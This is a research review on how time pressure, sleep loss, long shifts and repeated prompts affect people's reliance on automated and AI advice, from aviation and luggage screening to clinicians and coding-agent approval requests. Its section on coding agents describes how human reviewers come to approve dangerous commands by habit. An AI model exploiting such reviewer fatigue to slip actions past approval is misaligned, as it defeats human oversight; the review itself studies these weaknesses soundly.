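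The 1993 experiment is harder to interpret. Users of the alternating automation caught more failures than users of either constant kind, although its average reliability fell between the two, so the average failure rate does not easily explain the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues took the result to mean that constant reliability induces complacency. But checking more often is a sensible precaution when reliability keeps changing, because performance in the last ten minutes is a poor predictor of performance in the next ten.

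Researchers can establish complacency only by comparing how often people look at the automation with how often they should, not just by counting missed failures. They need records of where people looked, and they need to know how often the automation fails and how serious the consequences are. Both Army studies recorded eye movements, but Ranes and colleagues have not yet analysed theirs.

What an airline should do when its pilots miss automation failures depends on whether they look at the automation less than they should. If they do, training or reminders might help. If they are already dividing their attention well, telling them to watch the automation more closely will make them miss something else, and the airline would do better to give them fewer tasks or make failures easier to notice.

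## Experiments that put a deadline on automated advice

Most of the aviation experiments gave everyone the same amount of time, so they provide little evidence about how a deadline affects people's use of advice. Other experiments have given people the same aid but different amounts of time, using luggage X-rays, faces, logic puzzles and hotel reviews, among other things, and their results conflict.

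### When hurry made people follow a good aid

Rice and Keller (2009) found that time pressure could improve results on a detection task performed with a highly reliable automated aid. When participants had enough time, they tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) also varied the aid's reliability. Participants looked for targets in a simulated mission with an uninhabited aircraft, and those under time pressure again depended more on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and made it worse when the aid was unreliable.

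The same change in behaviour can produce both results. Let a be the share of the aid's outputs that are right and, as before, let H and F be the shares of right and wrong outputs that the person accepts. When there are only two possible answers:

joint accuracy = aH + (1 − a)(1 − F)

Suppose time pressure raises H from 90% to 98% and F from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented to illustrate how the outcome depends on the aid.

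| | Joint accuracy, unhurried | Joint accuracy, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right 95% of the time | 88.0% | 94.1% |
| Aid right 70% of the time | 78.0% | 74.6% |

With the better aid, hurried people get more answers right even though they catch only 20% of its errors instead of 50%. An improvement in combined accuracy therefore doesn't show that people under pressure are still checking the aid's advice.

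Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, varied both time pressure and search difficulty. Time pressure was less beneficial when targets were easy to find, presumably because people who can spot a target themselves gain less from following the aid.

People may also keep following an aid's advice after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had worked under time pressure in the first session continued to comply in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid, and they performed just as well. This habit was useful because the aid was so accurate, but it could have done harm if the aid had become less reliable between sessions.

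### Luggage and medical images

Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search a simulated medical image for target letters, with or without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people worse at detecting the letters when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. However, people with the aid did worse than the aid did by itself, whether or not they were hurried. Rice and Keller, by contrast, found that time pressure closed that gap.

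Participants also searched less of the image under time pressure, and less when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. But the participants did worse than the aid, so they must also have overruled it at the wrong times.

The two researchers also ran two luggage-screening experiments, which suggest that it matters whether advice comes before or after the inspection. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and time pressure made performance worse with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure made performance worse only for people working alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.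 People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself.

One possible explanation is that people search a bag less carefully after learning that it is probably safe, and 4.5 seconds leaves little time to make up for that. If they inspect the bag first, they form a separate judgement, which the aid can then correct. These results are for overall performance, though, so they don't show that people accepted less of the wrong advice when it came second.

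*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much of each bag people inspected. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives by moving a small window over a greyed-out X-ray image. They had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its verdict first.

The hurried group was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the group with more time. The hurried group searched faster, uncovering about 15% of the image per second instead of 11%, but it stopped after uncovering less of the image when a bag had no weapon. Participants also searched less of the bags without weapons when they had the aid. However, the deadline and the aid did not increase each other's effects, and Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried people depended more on the aid.

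The researchers point out that limited reliance on this aid made sense because participants were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). This justifies the unhurried group's behaviour better than that of the hurried group, which would have been right 85% of the time if it had always followed the aid's advice.

### Matching faces

Passport officers must quickly decide whether a traveller is the person in a photograph, and many have facial recognition software to help. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether they belonged to the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and gave a final answer. Neither answer had a time limit. The instructions gave the system's accuracy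 as 92.3%.

The system helped most when the viewing time was shortest. Accuracy rose from about 63% to 78% after a two-second view, and from about 68% to 80% after a ten-second view. Participants changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after two seconds and 14.8% after ten. Hua and colleagues note that people who had only two seconds made more mistakes, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more opportunities to change their answers. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that hurry made them more willing to defer.

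When the system was wrong, its verdict made people less accurate. Participants gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one on 138 of 774 such trials. Accuracy on these trials fell by 44% of its initial level after a two-second view, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten, but the effect of viewing time on this loss was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

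Participants' confidence in their own answers made more difference. On trials where the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time when their own answer was a guess and 6.7% when they had called it definite. A deadline that made people less confident could therefore cause more harmful switches, but participants' confidence was similar at all three viewing times.

In *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure* (2023), a University of Adelaide thesis, 56 students took part in a similar experiment with easier faces. They were right 84.5% of the time before seeing any advice, and viewing time had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how often they changed their answers. People usually take five or six seconds to match two faces when there is no limit, so a ten-second limit puts them under no pressure, and two seconds may be enough if the faces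 are easy.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effect of a deadline depends on when people see the AI's advice. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an effective but inferior one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

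The time pressure came from a 60-second countdown on each puzzle and a clock showing the time left in the session. The countdown turned orange and then red. It continued into negative numbers, and participants could still answer after it reached zero.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the timers. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or not the best.

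| | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Time per puzzle, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s |
| Advice after own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s |

The increase from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a deadline makes people accept more bad advice. Their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, however. Without AI, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51, so hurried people were much better off with the AI than without it. Accuracy with the AI fell so little partly because half of the advice that counted as bad named a workable medicine, which earned half a point. Accepting a workable answer when time is short can be a reasonable compromise.

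Overreliance also did not rise in every group. In another group, which received a random mixture of early advice, late advice and no advice, it was 50% without the timers and 44% with them.

People differed consistently in how much bad advice they accepted. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and the rest, and found that behaviour in the first half of the session predicted behaviour in the second. Among hurried participants who received the mixture, overreliers scored 70% on hard puzzles when the advice came after their own answer and 55% when it came first. The others scored about the same either way, but were slower when the advice came second. This analysis was exploratory and used only part of the sample, so the results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

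In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) set separate time limits for studying a problem before giving a first answer and for considering the AI's suggestion afterwards. Separate limits can show which part of the decision suffers, which a single countdown for the whole task can't do. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating numbers of objects. The effect of limiting study time depended on the task. People were less likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had less time to consider it.

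Perhaps a deadline makes people keep whichever answer they already have. People in the experiment by Cao and colleagues started with their own answer, while those who saw the AI's advice together with an alien puzzle started with the AI's. In both cases, replacing that answer took time. The luggage experiments fit this explanation less well. If early advice had become the default answer, a highly reliable aid should have protected hurried screeners, but their performance fell.

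### Deadlines and stakes

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared the pressure of a deadline with the pressure of having something to lose. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Participants normally earned a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. In the high-stakes condition they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and in the deadline condition they got the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

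When people could lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile, but people are right only about 55% of the time on these reviews, barely better than chance, so their checks probably caught few errors. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could test an answer by tracing the route, higher pay did reduce overreliance.

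The deadline had the opposite effect on speed and slightly reduced accuracy. Participants took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, finishing with 10 seconds to spare on average. One said that in the timed cases they "just went with" the AI's decision.

Haduong and Smith conclude that the stress of the deadline made people rely more on the AI, but the two ratios described earlier, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, do not fully support this. If people had only become more willing to follow the AI, their AI reliance would have risen and their self-reliance would have fallen. Among participants who received explanations with the advice, both ratios fell under the deadline, which looks more like people becoming worse at telling good advice from bad. The fall in self-reliance is the firmer result, because a statistical model of all the conditions showed no clear effect on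 AI reliance.

The deadline did the most harm when ChatGPT had written the explanations. Those explanations were poor evidence even without a deadline, because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict on the same review. Other ways of showing an aid's reasoning may work better under time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft tested this possibility with uninhabited vehicles in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*.

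### Why the results conflict

The table below compares the main experiments. Some entries in the last column give overall reliance or performance, which only indirectly show whether people accepted more wrong advice.

| Task | Time limit | How often the aid was right | Order of advice | Effect of less time on accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target search, Rice and colleagues | Tighter or looser | High or low | Before answer | Overall dependence rose |
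| Luggage, first of the pair | 4.5 or 9 s | High or low | Before inspection | Performance fell with or without the aid |
| Luggage, second of the pair | 4.5 or 9 s | High or low | After inspection | Performance fell only without the aid |
| Luggage with a moving window, Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 s | 85% | Before inspection | No sign of greater dependence |
| Faces, Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 s to view | 92.3% | After own answer | No significant change |
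| Alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues | 60 s countdown or none | 60% (best answer) | With the puzzle | Rose from 41% to 59% |
| Alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues | 60 s countdown or none | 60% (best answer) | After own answer | Rose slightly, from 36% to 44% |
| Hotel reviews, Haduong and Smith | 30 s for a bonus, or none | 50% | After own answer | Rose |

These results probably conflict largely because some aids were better than their users and others were not. Rice and Keller's aid was better, so people gained by complying with it. The 85% luggage aid was no better than its users, so they had little reason to rely on it. But people do not always match their reliance to the quality of the advice. In *Under Pressure*, a Utrecht University thesis, time pressure made people less inclined to reject low-quality AI advice but did not make them rely more on high-quality advice.

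The time limits also differed in how much they hurried people. Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's much tighter limits may have forced participants to depend on the aid. Unhurried participants took about 76 seconds over an alien puzzle, so a 60-second countdown put people under pressure. The 30-second limit for hotel reviews was about as long as people took anyway, but they still rushed. The pressure there came more from the visible clock and the bonus than from a lack of time.

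In the luggage experiment with the moving window, the program recorded "no weapon" if participants did not answer in time. A participant who believed a false alarm but was still looking for the gun when time ran out was therefore marked correct, as if they had resisted the bad advice. If the alarm was correct, the same delay counted as a missed weapon and as a failure to follow good advice. Each participant saw the aid raise 16 false alarms and miss only two weapons, so timeouts could have hidden some of the hurried group's dependence on it. Timeouts may also explain part of the rise in participants' missed weapons under time pressure, which was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for false alarms.

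Experiments also can't show whether time pressure increases unsafe reliance if they include few AI errors or don't analyze wrong and correct advice separately. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average alignment with the AI's advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, but the higher average could mean that people followed more good advice, more bad advice or both. Realistic aids make this harder to study because they are rarely wrong, so each participant sees few errors.

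Some experiments may also understate the effect of a deadline because they tested the same people with and without one. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute shifts that alternated between timers and no timers. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were gone, so the shifts without timers no longer represented unhurried work. They therefore gave each person only one condition in the larger experiment, where the effect appeared. Hua and colleagues and Haduong and Smith also tested the same people under all their time conditions, although they varied or balanced the order.

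## Sleep loss, long shifts and repeated approval requests

A deadline leaves people too little time to check an aid. Tired people may have all the time they need but be less able to use it. "Fatigue" is a loose word, though, and people use it for three processes with different causes:

- Sleep loss makes a person less alert on every task until they sleep.
- Long work on one task wears down attention to that task, even in someone who slept well.
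- Habituation is the decline in attention to a message or prompt as a person keeps seeing it.

Habituation can occur without tiredness. A programmer who slept for eight hours may approve the fortieth request of the morning without reading it. At the end of a night shift, sleep loss, long hours on the same task and habituation may act together. A nurse at six in the morning may have been awake since the previous afternoon, watched the same monitors for ten hours and heard the same alarm a hundred times. If the nurse ignores the next alarm, an investigator can't tell from the mistake alone whether sleep, a break or fewer alarms would have prevented it.

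### Sleepy operators who checked more

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) tested whether sleep loss makes people rely too much on an automated aid, and found the opposite. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within safe limits. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair.

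For much of each session, an automated aid diagnosed the cause. Half of the students then did the rest of the work themselves, while for the other half the aid also carried out the necessary steps once they confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check a diagnosis against the system's readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the researchers could record exactly what each student had checked.

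Every student did one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students encountered this error during the day and half at night.

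| | Day | Night, after 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had looked at, on average, about 62% of the readings needed to verify it, while the nine who did not follow it had looked at all of them. These errors therefore came from checking too little, unlike the cases Lyell and colleagues describe, in which people saw all the information and still followed wrong advice.

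The extra care at night had drawbacks. Students also had to click an icon as quickly as possible whenever it appeared, to confirm a communication link. During the day they responded faster when they had the aid, but at night their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid. They also rated the work as taking more effort at night.

Another drawback appeared in the last block, when students had to work without the aid. Those who had used the more automated version took longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those who had used the simpler version did not. Yet the more automated version had been better at maintaining students' speed while it was available. A control room that chose such an aid for its night shift would do well until the aid failed, and its staff would then be slower to identify faults.

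The experiment is good evidence that sleep loss doesn't always make people complacent, but weaker evidence that it makes them careful. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the main result rests on eight errors among 32 people. If sleep loss had no effect, the errors would still split at least as unevenly as seven to one about 4% of the time. The researchers' warning to check may also have made the students unusually careful. The students looked at more than 90% of the readings even by day, probably more than most people do in routine work.

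### Why tired people might take more care

Reichenbach and colleagues explain their results with the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey's compensatory control model, in which people who are tired or under stress protect the goals they consider most important by working harder and neglecting the others. The students treated diagnosis as their main task, so they kept up their performance on it and gave less attention to the communication link.

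The model alone does not predict that tired people will check more. Trusting the aid would also have saved effort, and earlier studies had found that sleep-deprived operators gathered less information. The inequality for checking also suggests that tired people will check less, because their checks are probably slower and less effective, and so less worth making.

Something else must therefore have changed. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the students knew they were impaired and tried to compensate, which would fit with research showing that sleep-deprived people take fewer risks. Students who neglected the communication link also gave up less by checking, because the time no longer had to come from another task they cared about.

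The researchers also suggest that checking helped the students stay awake by giving them something to do. That would help only people who have little else to do. A doctor with a full ward at four in the morning doesn't need extra tasks to stay awake, so the findings may not apply well to people who are both tired and busy.

### Other experiments on sleep loss

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues partly replicated the result in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They tested 49 people on the same simulator at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., but did not keep anyone awake overnight. The early-morning group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, this group also took more steps to verify it than they had for the previous, correct diagnosis. The afternoon group checked both diagnoses equally.

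The extra checking did not lead to better repairs. After the wrong diagnosis, on average only 17% of the repairs participants ordered were correct, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. These participants had less than an hour of training on the simulator, whereas Reichenbach's students practiced for four hours and then had to pass a test. Extra checking probably helps only people who understand the information they are checking.

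Clegg and colleagues also gave 47 people four tasks to do at once. Performance at 5 a.m. held up on most of them, but participants noticed only 64% of the red warning lights, compared with 85% at 5 p.m. This drop occurred only when the tracking task was at its hardest. People generally rate watching the lights as the least important of the four tasks, so the result fits the compensation account. It also suggests that compensation could be dangerous when a tired person sees checking the aid as a minor chore, unlike Reichenbach's students, who saw it as part of their main job. That person may stop checking to protect their performance on something else.

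Professionals in a more realistic task did not become more careful or accept more errors when tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 military personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. They searched sonar images, and an automated system circled possible targets for them to accept or reject. They used the system once while rested, again after midnight and again at 7 a.m., after about 24 hours awake.

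| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Right cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Time to finish | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

The evidence was too weak to show whether the small fall in accepted errors was real. The faster times do not suggest extra care, but the tired sessions always came last, so participants may have been faster because they were more practised. Practice could also have hidden some harm from sleep loss.

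Sleep loss made the participants worse at judging their own work. By the final session, they were more confident in their false alarms than when rested (2.5 rather than 2.1 on a five-point scale), while their confidence in correct detections had not changed. Compensating for sleep loss depends on knowing when to be careful, so this misplaced confidence could eventually undermine it, even though the participants also trusted the automated cues less.

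The clearest evidence that sleepy people are not more careful comes from an experiment with human advisers, *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016). In it, 96 students, about half of whom had spent the night awake, estimated the distances between European cities. After each estimate, they saw the estimate of one of two advisers and could revise their own. They knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the task and the other 52nd.

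| Weight of advice | Normal sleep | No sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Adviser ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Both advisers | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Sleep loss had the larger effect with the mediocre adviser, whose estimates were off by 55% on average. The sleepless students' first estimates were off by 52%, so they had little to gain from this adviser. With the better adviser, they improved more than the rested students did, and their final estimates were as accurate as the rested students'.

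Some of the increase may reflect random changes in tired students' estimates rather than advice-taking. Häusser and colleagues measured how far a student's estimate moved in either direction, so a tired student whose second estimate was merely less consistent would also score higher. Random changes can't explain why the increase was larger with the better adviser, but they could account for part of the increase with the mediocre one.

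The students in this experiment could not check a distance, so they had to trust either themselves or the adviser. People who doubt their own judgement have reason to choose the adviser. Reichenbach's students could respond to the same doubt by clicking on more readings. If that explains the difference, sleepy people will be most likely to over-rely on an AI assistant when its answers are hard to check. These studies did not test that directly, for instance by giving sleep-deprived people the same aid with and without access to the evidence.

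It is also unclear how far the other results generalise. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that fatigue had no effect on how well people performed after losing a highly automated aid. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes an experiment at Washington State University suggesting that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. An aid's first error is unexpected, so sleepy people might check the aid's output and still fail to change what they are doing, but the experiment did not involve an automated aid.

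### Long work on one task

The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2020) notes that drone operators often work eight-hour shifts with long periods in which little happens, and that few studies have examined when their performance starts to drop. A literature review by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also found little research on fatigue, shift work and duty hours among drone operators.

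In Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. An aid made recommendations when they counted symbols on an image and when they decided whether the system had correctly marked enemy tanks for attack. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 86.7% for others. The other tasks were few and easy, to make the work monotonous.

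On the harder task, judging the tanks, the students agreed with the aid less often as time went on, the opposite of what we would expect if tired people save effort by trusting automation. Compared with how often the aid was right, they relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. There was no clear trend on the easier task.

Wohleber suggests that evaluating the aid's advice had become an extra task, and that tired students dropped it by ignoring the aid. The study measured only overall agreement, so it can't show directly whether the students rejected more bad advice or more good. But their accuracy on the tank task also fell for much of the second hour, so they probably weren't just getting better at catching errors.

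The students' accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes, so they evidently had some capacity left. Part of what looks like exhaustion after long work may be a loss of motivation, which would be easier to reverse than the effects of a night without sleep.

Repeating a task for a long time can also make people more inclined to give the usual answer. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, had 80 students compare 200 pairs of photographs without an automated aid. In each block of 40 pairs, 37 showed the same person and three showed different people.

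| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, judged correctly | 66% | 81% |
| Different people, judged correctly | 74% | 53% |

Students' ability to tell matches from mismatches (d′) did not change significantly between blocks, but they became more biased towards answering "same" (c). Time pressure did not explain this shift, because half of the students began with the tightest time limits and half ended with them. Nearly all of the pairs matched, so total accuracy rose from about 67% to 79% even though students missed more mismatches. A supervisor who looked only at total accuracy would think the students' work was improving.

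The students knew that mismatches would be rare, so they may have learned to expect matches rather than grown tired. But Fysh and Bindemann cite an earlier experiment in which people increasingly answered "same" even though half of the pairs were mismatches, so learning that mismatches are rare can't explain that shift.

### When people ignore alerts

"Alert fatigue" usually means that people stop responding to warnings and reminders because they get so many. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that frequent false alarms led hospital staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse. Disregarding a system that may be right is the opposite error from accepting wrong advice.

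In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, and habituation, which they call desensitisation. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted about one in five.

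Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so two more would roughly halve it. The rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

The number of patients and visits per year made no difference. Being busy could still have an effect, because a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a particular visit. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described time pressure and information overload as causes. They also said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record for another purpose.

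Ancker and colleagues found no sign of habituation. If clinicians had got used to a reminder, they should have accepted it most often when it was new, but only one of six new reminders showed that pattern. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell late in the season because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and the paper cites a trial in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

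These results are observational, so they can't show that extra reminders caused clinicians to ignore more of them. Clinicians who received many reminders may also have received more irrelevant ones. The records don't show which dismissals were mistakes, and many were probably right, especially if the clinician had already considered the same reminder for the same patient.

Accepting one of these reminders usually meant more work, such as ordering a test, while dismissing it took a click. For an approval request, the quick choice is to say yes. People who want to get past an interruption can therefore ignore alerts and still approve requests, so alert fatigue does not show that busy people distrust automated systems.

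### Approval requests from coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. Some agents ask the user for permission before running each command, because a command could delete files or send private data elsewhere. A long session may include dozens of these requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on approval requests. The company, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

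Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check that the company was introducing stopped most of the same commands.

The overall figure is striking because the command was meant to be obviously dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. But they worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not affect them. In the earlier inequality, both the loss (L) and the tester's share of it (s) were close to zero, so approving without reading was a sensible way to finish the job. Programmers working on their own projects have more to lose and may read more carefully.

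Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its product, and poor results for human reviewers supported that change. The company chose both the comparison and the dangerous commands. The count of 143 may still be correct, but an independent replication with people's own code would be more convincing.

The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret, because tiredness from long work, habituation or differences between testers could have caused it. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If the command's position depended on how many requests a tester got through, testers who approved everything quickly would have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request before seeing the command.

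Testers may also have reasonably concluded from experience that dangerous commands were rare. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are could put the chance that the next one is dangerous at about 1 in 7 after seeing five harmless commands, and about 1 in 52 after seeing 50. A tester who reasons this way will read less carefully as the session goes on, even without being tired or inattentive. On a real project, though, a 1-in-52 chance of losing a company's database would still justify reading the request.

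It is also unclear whether testers became worse at recognising danger or just readier to approve. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands, but it does say that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use. Suppose that testers early in a session also approved 97% of harmless commands, along with 83% of the dangerous ones. Their d′ would be about 0.93. If they then became readier to approve but were just as good at telling the two apart, they could reach the later figure with only a small change in how they treated harmless commands:

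| | Harmless commands approved | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 97% | 83% |
| After 50 requests | 99.5% | 95% |

Such a shift would resemble the way the students matching faces drifted towards answering "same". In a company's logs, it would appear as a 2.5-percentage-point rise in approvals, which would be easy to miss.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The company points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which suggests they don't approve everything by habit. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and most single commands don't give them that reason to refuse. To find out whether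 repetition itself makes people careless, researchers would have to place the dangerous command at random, vary the number of earlier requests separately from the hours worked, and count refusals of harmless commands too.

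## Clinical decision support in busy practice

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a warning about a drug or a suggested diagnosis. Clinicians often use it when they are busy and tired. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch such a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. The flight-simulator experiments support the first two conditions, but the third is less certain because Reichenbach's sleep-deprived students checked more. Few experiments with clinicians have varied time or workload.

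### Where advice arrives and what it costs to check

Prescribing software typically shows an alert after the doctor enters a drug, and the doctor can check the alert in a drug reference. Checking for dangers the software missed takes longer, because the doctor has to look up every drug on the patient's medication list.

Image reading has the same asymmetry. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a clinician can easily inspect a region that the software has marked, but must search the whole image to check it when nothing is marked. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

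Checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 spent an average of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without access, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who can't tell when the AI is right may reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

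In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received suggestions while still questioning the patient. Checking a suggestion then competes with listening for their attention. The study reports a sign of overreliance.

According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. That is enough time to read a short AI-drafted reply but rarely enough to compare it with the patient's record.

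AI drafts of replies to patients do not reliably save time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. When it would, a doctor can save time with the draft only by editing it less than it needs.

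An AI-drafted consultation note is probably harder to check than a message, because the clinician has to compare it with their memory of the conversation. A doctor who leaves the day's notes until evening may read them carefully and still miss an error because they no longer remember details such as which ear hurt.

### The time limit that Goddard dropped

Later papers often cite Goddard's systematic review for the idea that time pressure makes clinicians rely too much on decision support. The review is part of Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012). The review's pooled analysis found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice did. Negative consultations made up 6% to 11% of cases in four studies that counted them.

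Goddard's review lists time pressure and workload as likely causes of unsafe reliance, but on weak evidence. It cites Sarter and Schroeder's aircraft icing experiment for time pressure, but that experiment did not vary time pressure. On task difficulty, it cites one experiment with the opposite result, in which people did better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely.

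Goddard planned to fill this gap with an experiment in which some general practitioners would have about 20 to 30 seconds per decision. Too few doctors responded, so Goddard dropped the time limit. The doctors with the least time are probably the least likely to volunteer, which is a problem for any research on hurried clinicians.

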